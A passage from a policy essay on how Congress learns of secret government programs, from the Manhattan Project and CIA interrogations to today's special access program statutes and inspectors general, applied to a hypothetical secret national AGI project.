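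Members who lose a vote on disclosure, or never get one, have some constitutional protection if they speak anyway. The Speech or Debate Clause provides that nobody may question senators and representatives "in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that the government could not prosecute Gravel or question an aide over the meeting, but that the clause did not cover Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers.

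The clause protects members from prosecutors and courts, but their colleagues can still punish them. Section 8 bars individual senators from disclosing information about lawful intelligence activities on their own, and the penalties include censure, removal from the committee and expulsion from the Senate. In an analysis, the CIA counted this among the resolution's good points. A senator who broke the rule would probably also lose access to further classified information, a loss that would be greatest for the members who know the most.

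### The CIA interrogation program

After September 11, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding (simulated drowning) and sleep deprivation for up to 180 hours. The fullest public account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014).

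The CIA first briefed the Senate committee's leaders on the techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them. Bob Graham, then chairman, asked for more information that year. The CIA did not respond, and noted in internal messages that Graham would leave the committee in January. In 2009 the agency gave Graham four dates on which it said it had briefed him about the program. Graham checked the notebooks in which he recorded his days and said that he had not been briefed on three of those dates.

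Rockefeller had much the same trouble with this program as with Stellar Wind. The CIA rejected his questions and sometimes barred him from consulting his own counsel. In 2005 it refused to give him more than 100 documents cited by its inspector general, whose critical review had reached the agency's leadership the year before. In *Additional Views*, published with the study, Rockefeller called the briefings a "box checking exercise" that let the administration claim it had informed Congress.

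The other members of the committee learned of the techniques on September 6, 2006, the day President Bush acknowledged the program in a speech. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

The CIA had meanwhile been less strict about secrecy with people who might help it. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that in October and November 2005, at the direction of Vice President Cheney's office, the agency briefed selected Republican senators who were not on the committee. The Senate had just passed a bill on the treatment of detainees. CIA officials were also giving journalists classified information, some of it inaccurate. A senior counterterrorism official wrote to a colleague that year, "We either get out and sell, or we get hammered," and added that Congress might cut the agency's powers and budget. These disclosures are difficult to reconcile with the argument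 that briefing another dozen cleared senators posed too great a risk.

#### Was it a covert action?

Whether it was legal to brief so few people on the interrogation program depends partly on whether the program was a covert action. Dennis Blair told senators before his confirmation as Director of National Intelligence that it was not, and that it should not have come under the rules for limited notice (Federation of American Scientists, 2009). Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, said it "began life as a covert action". Leon Panetta, before he became CIA director, left the question unanswered. Neither Blair nor Panetta had seen the classified details when they spoke.

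The Senate study partly supports Hayden. On September 17, 2001, Bush signed a covert action document that authorized the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists but did not mention interrogation. If the program was a covert action, the president could restrict notice to congressional leaders. But the law also required notice of significant changes, and adopting waterboarding was surely one. If the program was not a covert action, the full committees should have heard about it years earlier.

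#### How the committee investigated

Telling the full committees soon made a difference. About a year later, House and Senate negotiators added a clause to the 2008 intelligence authorization bill limiting the CIA to the techniques in the Army's published field manual. Both chambers passed the bill in February 2008. Bush vetoed it on March 8, and the committees lost both the clause and that year's authorization bill.

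The investigation began after another press disclosure, a New York Times report on December 7, 2007, that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. Hayden told the committee that the agency had considered the destruction acceptable partly because Congress had not asked for the tapes, but the committee had not known they existed. When the committee's chairman, Feinstein (2014), released the study, she said in her speech, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, that CIA records showed the agency destroyed the tapes shortly after its lawyers worried that Congress might learn of them.

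Hayden offered the committee written cables describing the same sessions, and four staff members read them. Their summary described brutal interrogations around the clock, whereas Hayden had told senators about techniques such as a "tummy slap". Aides told the Daily Herald that some senators were outraged and others muttered that the material should never become public. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate.

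A small team then spent almost four years reading more than six million pages of cables, emails and other records. The CIA insisted that they work on computers in a building it leased, outside the Capitol. The finished study had more than 6,700 pages and 38,000 footnotes. The committee approved it in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6.

The committee found that the CIA's own records contradicted some of what it had told Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. The interrogations were harsher than the CIA had described. The CIA had also cited foiled plots and captured terrorists as proof that the techniques worked. The staff examined 20 of the most prominent examples and rejected them all, because the information had played no role, was already available from other sources or came from a detainee before the CIA used the techniques. Hayden told foreign ambassadors that every member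 of the committee was "fully briefed", although several senators had written to him to object.

#### The rebuttals

The CIA answered the study in June 2013 with a 122-page response. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) reports that when the summary came out, CIA director John Brennan admitted to "shortcomings" but maintained that the interrogations had produced useful intelligence and that the agency had not misled the rest of the government. The Senate Intelligence Committee's Republicans sided with the CIA and accused the Democrats of a flawed and biased review, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014). In minority views that the committee released with the study, the Republicans also contested the study's account of when the CIA had briefed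 Congress and how many members had access.

The critics fairly complain that the investigators did not interview the people who ran the program. Feinstein explained that a Justice Department criminal investigation put potential witnesses at legal risk, so the CIA would not order them to cooperate. The Republicans withdrew from the study over the same investigation. The staff relied instead on written records and on interviews that the CIA's inspector general and historians had already conducted. The lack of new interviews probably matters most for judging the program's effectiveness, because it is hard to prove from documents what the CIA would have learned without coercion.

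It matters less for what the CIA told Congress, which the staff could check by comparing briefing records with cables. Stephen Preston, the agency's top lawyer, conceded in written answers to Senator Mark Udall that CIA briefings had included "inaccurate information" and that the agency's efforts "fell well short" of current standards for informing the committees. Udall described these answers in his views published with the study.

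#### The CIA searches the investigators' computers

In January 2014 Brennan told the committee's leaders that CIA employees had searched the part of the leased facility's network reserved for the Senate staff. The agency suspected that the staff had obtained an internal CIA review it had not meant to give them. Feinstein protested publicly in March that the search might have violated the separation of powers, and Brennan at first denied any wrongdoing. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files or had others do so, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department declined to open a formal investigation, and a review board appointed by Brennan later recommended no discipline.

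The committee had agreed to work in the CIA's building and on its computers as a condition of access. Overseers of an AGI program might have to accept a similar arrangement, since its developers would not let model weights or training records leave their systems. The developers could then watch what the overseers read.

#### What the public finally saw

In April 2014 the committee voted 12 to 3, by Feinstein's count, to seek release of the study's executive summary. On August 1 the executive branch returned a version with so much blacked out that the committee could not use the remaining text to support its findings. Wyden had already reminded reporters about Section 8. After four more months of negotiation, the redactions fell to about 7 percent, and the committee published the roughly 500-page summary on December 9.

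The Democrats were then weeks away from losing their Senate majority. Richard Burr, the Republican who became chairman in January 2015, asked the Obama administration to return the copies of the full study that Feinstein had sent to agencies. Even when a committee is the public's best source on a secret program, that can change with its chairman.

### The phone records program

The interrogation case mostly concerns what the committees did not know, but in the phone records case they knew the essential facts for years and could not tell anyone.

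The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk as part of Stellar Wind. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 the agency relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The secret surveillance court accepted that records of almost everyone's calls could qualify. A citizen could read the statute closely without learning that the government was using it this way.

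Congress had to vote periodically to renew Section 215. In December 2009 the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a classified paper describing the program and asked them to make it available to all members. Both committees told their colleagues they could come and read it. The department sent an updated paper in February 2011. The Senate committee again notified all senators, but the House committee did not send a similar notice to representatives, many of whom were newly elected. Its leaders later said they had offered briefings instead. The House voted that May to extend the law for four years, and some members said afterward that they had not known about the program.

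Even those who read the paper could not use it in debate. On the Senate floor in May 2011, Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Because he could not say what the interpretation was, listeners learned that something was wrong but could not tell what to object to. Journalists have since nicknamed such warnings "the Wyden siren", according to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026).

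At a public hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question the day before. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and added, "Not wittingly." Committee members had the information to know this was false, but none of them corrected it publicly. The public found out in June, when newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Clapper later apologized to the committee, saying he had been thinking of a different program.

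The committee stayed quiet partly because of secrecy, but most members probably also thought the program lawful and useful. Feinstein and the committee's senior Republican, Saxby Chambliss, defended it after the leak, and judges on the surveillance court had approved it repeatedly. Wyden might have lost a vote under Section 8. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not authorize the program, and weeks later Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection. In his own views on the interrogation study, Wyden argued that the surveillance and interrogation programs both rested on secret interpretations of law, and that there is "no substitute for oversight from the public itself".

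#### The same problem in 2026

The dispute over Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications, followed a similar course. On April 30, Wyden withheld his consent to a 45-day extension of the law until Cotton and Warner, the committee's leaders, agreed to request the release of the surveillance court's March 17 opinion, which was still secret. The administration later refused the request. Cotton accused Wyden of distorting classified material in public and warned, "One of these days there are going to be some consequences." The Speech or Debate Clause protected Wyden from prosecution for his remarks, but not from consequences imposed by Cotton as chairman.

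In his June letter to colleagues, Wyden also cited public evidence that searches in a category that includes American politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI would not explain why. Section 702 lapsed on June 12. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), surveillance could continue under the court's existing orders for up to a year after the court issued them, so the secret opinion remained in effect after the statute it interpreted had lapsed.

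Federal law requires the executive branch to declassify such an opinion within 180 days, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*. That period ended in mid-September. In late October Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. On November 24 the privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. The leaders of the Senate committee had not obtained its release by then, despite their bipartisan request and the legal deadline.

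### Why members do not look harder

The committees' powers look weaker in these cases than on paper, and political scientists have tried to explain why. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), Amy Zegart of Stanford found that the intelligence committees were less active than committees covering subjects such as banking and commerce, using measures such as the number of hearings they held and the amount of legislation they handled. Hearing counts are a rough measure because they miss informal briefings and reveal little about the quality of the questions, but Zegart's explanation does not depend on them alone.

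Zegart argues that voters rarely reward members for intelligence work. Members of the agriculture committee can take credit for helping farmers at home, whereas members of the intelligence committee may spend hundreds of hours on work they cannot mention. Few interest groups follow intelligence closely enough to teach members about it or complain when they neglect it. Congress has also made expertise harder to acquire. The Senate limited members of its committee to eight years until 2004, and the House kept its own limit. Such limits prevent members from growing too close to the agencies, but they also remove members who have learned what to ask.

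In a 2008 article, Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Senate's 1975 investigation of the intelligence agencies, sorted committee members into ostriches, who avoid looking; cheerleaders, who mainly promote the agencies; skeptics, who distrust whatever the agencies do; and guardians, who support the agencies but question them closely. Oversight therefore varies greatly depending on who sits on the committees, even under the same rules and clearances. Johnson also found that members' attention rises after a scandal or an intelligence failure and then fades.

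This pattern fits a distinction Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew in 1984 between two kinds of congressional oversight, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". On patrol, legislators look for problems themselves. With fire alarms, they wait for affected citizens, interest groups or journalists to complain, which takes less time and effort and lets them concentrate on matters people care about. Fire alarms mostly don't work for secret programs, because the people affected do not know enough to complain. The committees then have to patrol, which their members have the least incentive to do. Their inquiry into CIA interrogations started with a newspaper story, and Congress changed the phone records program after a leak.

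A secret AGI program might give members stronger motives to pay attention, since data centers and large contracts would bring money to particular states and districts. But those motives would lead members to protect the program's budget, and a member who pressed its managers about safety would still have little to show voters.

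## Reporting rules for secret technology programs, from the atomic bomb onward

Research to build AGI would probably not be a covert action, and it might not count as an intelligence activity either. In that case, Congress would have to learn of it through separate rules for secret weapons and other technology. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during World War II, is the usual model for a national AGI program, and no such rules existed then. Officials decided for themselves which legislators to tell, and they told hardly anyone until they needed more money.

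### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

At first the War Department paid for the bomb with money that Congress had approved for other things. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, named two sources, the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers and a fund for "expediting production". Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, called getting money from Congress while keeping the project secret a "constant problem".

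By 1944 officials feared that Germany might be moving faster, and diverting funds was no longer enough. They decided to ask Congress for $800 million specifically for the bomb and to ask a few congressional leaders to hide the request, New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson recounted in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson went to the Capitol with General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office. They met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June Stimson and Bush met four senators: the two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and two members of the Appropriations Committee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. One senator was invited by phone an hour beforehand and told not to tell even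 his staff where he was going.

The officials told these legislators what the money was for. Thomas later described his amazement at hearing that a single plane could drop a bomb with tens of thousands of times the power of TNT. He had never heard the word "fission" before. The leaders of 1944 may have learned more about the basic purpose of their program than some of those who attended the Stellar Wind briefings six decades later learned about theirs.

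But the officials wanted help more than scrutiny, and they asked the leaders to conceal the money and keep their colleagues from discussing it. The $800 million went into a military spending bill under "expediting production", and Edmondson found that nobody questioned that line in either chamber's debates. After the war, Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, disclosed that congressional leaders had told other members the money was for the war effort and was not to be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

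*The day Roosevelt approved the Manhattan Project* puts the project's total cost at about $2 billion. Of the 531 members of Congress, seven or eight knew in 1944 that they were paying for an atomic bomb. A 1961 study by Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, instead described the chairmen of four committees as an informal group that knew of the project and passed its funding requests along. The count depends partly on what qualifies as knowing, because members of at least two appropriations subcommittees had heard in closed session that a large secret project existed, but not what it was.

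Even the small group was not completely secure. Rayburn told a historian that he once came upon one of the informed members talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about the project, and the reporter kept quiet. Wartime press censorship probably helped. Edmondson thinks senior members of the national security committees still tend to keep what they hear to themselves, although people she spoke to in Congress doubted that anyone could keep such a secret there today.

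### Two legislators who asked questions

Legislators outside the group could tell that something large was under way. About 120,000 people worked at the project's sites, according to Patterson, and members heard stories from constituents about waste and expensive housing.

In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating war production, began asking about a plant connected with the project. Stimson telephoned and asked him not to inquire further, and Truman dropped the matter. At one point his committee also decided to visit the site near Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused. Truman became vice president in January 1945 but still did not learn about the bomb. Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing in late April, after Franklin Roosevelt's death had made him president.

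Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, was harder to put off. He toured military sites at his own expense looking for waste, and he grew suspicious of the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the Army would not let him in. In early 1944 Patterson persuaded him to postpone a visit.

A year later the War Department was short of money again. Patterson told another House subcommittee that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, declined to answer several other questions and met no opposition. Engel was angry that the department refused to give him any details. At a meeting with him and two friendlier colleagues, Patterson described the project as the department's most secret and most important, vouched for the scientists and companies involved, and said that he did not know its nature himself. Engel replied that he had a duty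 to find out what public money was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

Patterson proposed to give Engel a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. "I believe that this will satisfy him for the time being," he wrote to Stimson. Patterson needed an answer by Tuesday night because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report the next day.

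This timing suggests that Engel's influence came mostly from the prospect of a public argument. He could threaten one because he had not agreed to secrecy. Rayburn and the others knew much more than he did, but they had already agreed to keep the subject out of debate.

Patterson also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the main sites. Roosevelt approved a trip to Oak Ridge, and Truman approved it again after Roosevelt died. Engel and a handful of colleagues went in 1945, when the project had already spent well over half of its eventual total. Groves wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson found no record of what Engel himself thought, and she advises caution about some of Groves's stories.

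The managers of a secret AGI program could satisfy an inquisitive legislator in much the same way, with figures for a data center's land, buildings and electricity. Those figures might reveal waste, but very little about what the system could do or who would control it.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After Hiroshima, Congress wanted a permanent part in decisions about atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the work to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. Each chamber supplied nine members, no more than five of them from one party. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee was probably the most powerful in the history of Congress.

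The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received every bill on the subject and could report legislation directly to both chambers. If the House and Senate passed different versions, members of the joint committee worked out the compromise. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required all other agencies to provide any information on atomic energy that the committee requested. Most committees could have four professional and six clerical staff, but the joint committee averaged about 20 and could also use the agencies' personnel.

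The committee got much of its information early enough to act on it. From 1951 the commission had to submit any proposal to exchange restricted atomic data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days, during which Congress could block it. Congress later applied similar waiting periods to some contracts and classification decisions. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions by a vote of one or both chambers alone. Congress could still revive the waiting period for an AGI program, but to stop a decision it would have to pass a law or withhold money.

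The intelligence committees later received the same right to be "fully and currently informed" but have struggled to use it, so the joint committee's strength must have come partly from something else. Green and Rosenthal pointed to its "positive sense of mission". Its members believed in nuclear power and weapons, and they pushed a willing but cautious commission to expand its programs. One scholar credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* from opponents in the Navy.

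Critics saw the same enthusiasm as a conflict of interest. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". One of its members, Representative Craig Hosmer, had complained in 1960 that nobody was quite sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. The committee could not easily investigate a decision impartially if it had helped make it.

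The committee sometimes opposed the commission. When the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information in the 1950s, Senator Clinton Anderson led a long fight against him. But the fight was over the committee's right to take part, not over whether the programs were safe or necessary. A committee that shared an AGI program's goals might similarly get more information than a skeptical one and be less inclined to use it to slow the program down.

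The rest of Congress also gained little from the committee's knowledge. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years when he joined the joint committee in 1971 and first learned how many atomic weapons the military had, where they were and how the Pentagon bought them. Other members of Congress usually followed the joint committee's lead, and it settled many important questions in negotiations with the executive branch instead of in open debate.

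The joint committee's position weakened in the 1970s as groups outside Congress raised concerns about the safety of nuclear power plants. These critics could examine civilian reactors, but outside critics of a secret weapons program or a secret AGI program would have much less to examine. Other committees gradually took over parts of the joint committee's work, and Congress abolished it in August 1977.

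In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks recommended the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as one possible model for intelligence oversight, but neither chamber adopted the idea. How Congress should oversee nuclear weapons is also still an open question. In *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, Representative Garamendi (2026) called for a new era of congressional responsibility for nuclear weapons policy.

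### Today's rules for special access programs

Congress now relies mainly on rules about who must be told of secret programs. For the Pentagon's special access programs, section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, passed in 1987, requires the secretary of defense to report to the "defense committees". These are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and the two defense appropriations subcommittees.

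Under the section as written, a report is due by March 1 each year. It must give the total budget request for special access programs and, for each program, a brief description, the main milestones, past costs, and estimated costs for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that. A separate report, due by February 1, must list new programs, justify the extra secrecy, and identify any existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. This could help a committee notice two secret AGI projects doing the same work.

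Under a stricter rule in force since October 1991, the Pentagon may not begin a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. The program does not need the committees' approval, but they can use the 30 days to ask questions and threaten its funding.

The secretary may waive the requirement to include information in a report if including it would harm national security. Officials call programs with these waivers waived special access programs. The secretary must then give the missing information, and the reason for the waiver, to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. That means eight people for the four full committees, but the statute also counts two subcommittees, so the number could reach 12 if different members lead them.

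The waiver covers only the contents of reports. It does not mention the 30-day rule, so on a plain reading all the defense committees should still hear about a waived program before it begins. The Pentagon could argue that telling a committee's two leaders amounts to notifying the committee. Other members would find that argument hard to contest, since they would not know the program existed.

The annual reports may no longer be compulsory. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* still contained the duty to submit them in August 2026, but according to an editorial note to section 119, the requirements for both annual reports ended on December 31, 2021. Unless a later law revived them, the 30-day notice is the strongest protection left in the section. Congress did not specify what the notice must contain, so a sentence not much more informative than "expediting production" might satisfy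 it.

Even if the Pentagon filed every report, the reports would have a more basic weakness for overseeing AGI. Congress designed them around the usual problems with buying weapons, mostly cost and delay. The Pentagon would not have to describe dangerous abilities that appeared in testing, say who could give the system orders, or explain how anyone would shut it down. The committees could ask about all of this, but they would have to know enough to raise the questions.

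A parallel rule covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons arm. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* requires the agency to report on its special access programs to the congressional defense committees each February, with the same information on costs and milestones. It also bars the agency from starting a new one without notifying the committees and waiting 30 days.

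### One AGI project in four places

Suppose the government wants to train an AGI system in secret, and officials can choose where to put the project. Their choice would considerably change which legislators have a right to know about it, even if the researchers, computers and risks stayed the same.

| Where the project sits | Who must have notice before it starts | Waiting period | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
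| Pentagon, as a special access program | Both Armed Services and both Appropriations committees | 30 days | 10 U.S.C. 119 |
| Energy Department, nuclear weapons arm, as a special access program | The same four committees | 30 days | 50 U.S.C. 2426 |
| Energy Department, elsewhere, as a special access program | The top two leaders of each chamber, the committees responsible for the department, and the main oversight committee in each chamber | 30 days | 50 U.S.C. 3348 |
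| Intelligence agency, as a controlled access program | Both intelligence committees, both Appropriations committees, and the top two leaders of each chamber | None | 50 U.S.C. 3091a |
| Private company with no classified contract | Nobody in Congress | None | None of these |

#### The Pentagon

If the defense committees received notice on March 1, 2027, the Pentagon could start work on March 31. Assuming the annual reports are still required, it would have to justify the new program by February 1, 2028, and report its costs a month later. An AI project could train and replace several models in that time.

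Section 119 applies only if the Pentagon calls the project a special access program. If officials only classified it as Top Secret, the committees would have to find it in budget documents or ask the right question. Officials could also add the work to an existing special access program. The law requires notice of a new program but does not clearly require notice of a new project inside an existing one.

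The Pentagon also has a lighter set of need-to-know controls, known as alternative compensatory control measures. The U.S. Code's *Title 10, §119a* sets similar reporting duties for programs under these controls. It also bars the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence from taking away the defense committees' existing access to classified programs. This would help with programs the committees already knew about, but it would not alert them to new ones.

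#### The Energy Department

The department's weapons arm runs Los Alamos, so the legislators who oversee Pentagon projects would also oversee a project there. They know a lot about weapons budgets and perhaps less about the department's civilian computing.

The rest of the department falls under section 3348 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), which requires reporting to a much wider group. The department must notify congressional leaders, the committees that authorize and fund it, and each chamber's general government oversight committee of a special access program. It may leave sensitive information out of its reports, but it must give that information to the same committees. On paper, at least, leaving it out does not reduce the number of people who know. Officials who wanted fewer overseers would therefore have a reason to put the project in the weapons arm, whatever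 the technical merits.

The U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*, a remnant of the joint committee's law, also requires the secretary of energy to keep the committees responsible for the department informed about its activities. This could cover an AGI project that was not a special access program, but a department lawyer might argue that the provision concerns only nuclear work because it belongs to the atomic energy laws.

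#### An intelligence agency

Intelligence agencies put their most sensitive work into controlled access programs, their version of special access programs. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, an agency must notify the intelligence and Appropriations committees and the top leaders of both chambers before setting one up. The law doesn't require a 30-day wait, so work could start the same day. The Director of National Intelligence must then brief them on every program at least twice a year, and whenever one of the committees or leaders asks.

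In some ways this is the best of the four arrangements. The notice rule covers new compartments inside an existing program, which closes the gap in the Pentagon's rule. For programs and compartments created since December 23, 2024, the agency may not spend intelligence funds until it has given notice. This probably has more force than a duty to report, because breaking the rule would require finance officials as well as program managers to ignore it. The agency must also give notice before moving a capability out of the program, with exceptions for urgent counterintelligence problems and reorganizations. A trained model could be such a capability, so Congress might hear about it when the agency handed it to the military. The section has no waiver that lets the agency limit notice to committee leaders.

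An agency could avoid these rules by running the project outside a controlled access program. If the research counted as an intelligence activity, the agency would still have to keep the intelligence committees informed. The agency itself decides which activities are significant enough to report, according to the Congressional Research Service, and then generally has 14 days to report them. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the agency does not need the committees' approval before starting an activity, as is also true of covert action.

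#### A private company

These statutes bind only federal bodies, so a company that built AGI with its own money and without a classified contract would not have to notify Congress under any of them. Other laws might require it to disclose some information to regulators or investors. But if it kept its progress secret, the leaders of the intelligence committees might know no more about that progress than the public did.

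Different rules apply if the government takes part. An intelligence agency must inform Congress about activities that others carry out "for or on behalf of" the government, so it could not avoid this duty by having a company do its intelligence work without a contract. The duty falls only on the agency, though, so the company could stay silent.

The White House might also direct the work itself. In 2022 Congress passed a rule for secret programs that other statutes don't cover, including those set up "at the direction of the President". Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, the responsible office must notify the Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker and the House minority leader, and then wait 30 days. It cannot spend money on the program until it has briefed them.

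This is an improvement on 1944, when officials could choose whom to tell. But the group is even smaller than Stimson's, and none of the four needs experience with weapons, intelligence or AI. The spending ban would also do little if the company paid for everything. And if White House officials steered the company through phone calls and private meetings, without a formal program, they could claim there was nothing to report.

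Congress could still subpoena the company. That might even work better than subpoenaing the executive branch, since the Senate can sue a private party that refuses to comply. But Congress would first have to suspect that there was something to find, as Engel did when the Army kept him out of Oak Ridge.

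## What inspectors general have found inside secret programs

An inspector general has cleared staff, an office in the agency and a legal right to see its records, whereas Representative Engel could not get into Oak Ridge until the Army agreed to show it to him. Congress created these offices mainly to find fraud and waste, but since 2001 several of them have investigated interrogation, surveillance and other secret work. Their reports are some of the best evidence of what cleared overseers can discover when they have time and documents.

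### Five offices with different reach

More than 50 federal agencies had an inspector general by 2012 (Sinnar, *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*, 2012). Most of these inspectors general work under the Inspector General Act of 1978, but the CIA's has worked under a separate statute, with similar powers, since 1989. The president appoints the inspectors general of the CIA and the Justice and Defense departments, and the Senate confirms them. The NSA's director appointed the agency's inspector general until 2014, when Congress gave that power to the president.

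The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department's inspector general can examine it too. The Justice Department's inspector general covers the FBI, but as of 2012 had to refer allegations of misconduct by the department's attorneys to another office, which Sinnar considered less independent. This gap matters because secret programs often rely on secret legal opinions.

In 2010 Congress added an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, who works in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and can examine programs that involve several agencies. Before that, the inspectors general of five agencies had to work together on the 2009 report on Stellar Wind. A secret AGI project split between an Energy Department laboratory, the NSA and a contractor might need a similar joint review, because a single agency's inspector general would see only part of it. The DOJ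 Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) explains that other agencies' activities were outside the office's jurisdiction. With few exceptions, its investigators did not ask those agencies for records that the FBI had never received.

### From complaint to published report

Congress can order a review by statute, as it did for the 2007 audit of national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. Other reviews start inside the agency. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), the CIA's deputy director for operations told the inspector general in November 2002 that the agency was detaining and interrogating terrorists abroad. Two months later he reported allegations that staff had used unauthorized techniques on a detainee,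 Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Some employees also worried about possible human rights violations. The CIA had captured its first important prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in March 2002, so the inspector general seems to have had no official word of the program for about eight months.

The office then collects records and interviews people. According to an appendix by the CIA Office of Inspector General, a team of about a dozen, including investigators, inspectors, an auditor and a lawyer, obtained more than 38,000 pages and conducted over 100 interviews for the interrogation review. The CIA's director was among those interviewed. People outside the government can refuse to be interviewed. Two witnesses did so in the Justice Department inspector general's 2019 review, and the office had no power to compel them. Engineers at an AI company might also refuse unless the company's contract required them to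 cooperate.

An inspector general normally shows the agency a draft before finishing a report, so the agency can correct mistakes, dispute findings and point out classified passages. A declassified memo from the CIA (2004) shows that its medical office wrote to the inspector general about the draft interrogation review in January of that year, almost four months before the final version. Reports often include the agencies' formal comments. The 2007 audit has an appendix with responses from the attorney general, the Director of National Intelligence and the FBI.

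The full classified report goes to the agency's leaders and to Congress, and sometimes to others. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Letter re Final Report of Special Review* (2004) accompanied a copy for Brent Scowcroft, who had asked for one as chairman of the Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House panel that looks into possibly illegal intelligence activity.

Publishing is harder, because an inspector general cannot declassify an agency's secrets. For the public version of the 2007 audit, the Justice Department's inspector general deleted whatever the department considered classified. In 2016, in connection with a lawsuit by The New York Times, the office released the audit again with passages restored on two pages. The CIA interrogation review took longer to come out. One release withheld in full pages 95 to 109, which included all the conclusions and recommendations. The ACLU's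 *CIA Office of Inspector General's May 2004 Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2009) dates a fuller release to August 24, 2009, more than five years after the inspector general finished the review. Another version followed in 2016 after an ACLU lawsuit. According to Document Afterlives' *CIA OIG Special Review*, it included details about psychologists who acted as interrogators and the use of cold water on detainees.

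### The CIA's interrogation review

In August 2002 the Justice Department approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, relying on the CIA's account of how interrogators would apply them. The CIA had said that interrogators might repeat some techniques but that the repetition "will not be substantial". The CIA Office of Inspector General found that the waterboarding of two detainees went beyond this account. Sinnar points out that the CIA waterboarded one detainee 183 times. Interrogators also used methods that nobody appears to have authorized. The Torture Database's *Special Review* lists mock executions, a handgun and a power drill among them, and notes that the review describes a detainee's death after four days of detention and brutal interrogation.

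In late 2002, before the inspector general's review, a CIA lawyer watched the agency's 92 videotapes of interrogations and reported no deviation from the Justice Department's guidance or the written record. The inspector general's staff then reviewed the same tapes, along with logs and cables, and the office's conclusion was more critical. The CIA later destroyed the tapes.

The review also records a complaint from the head of the CIA's medical office that nobody had consulted the office when the agency first weighed the risks. The office thought the military training the CIA had relied on was so different from the CIA's own waterboarding that it was almost irrelevant. It saw no reason to have assumed that using the technique so often and so intensely was effective or medically safe. A committee leader briefed without notes or staff would have had little chance of learning this.

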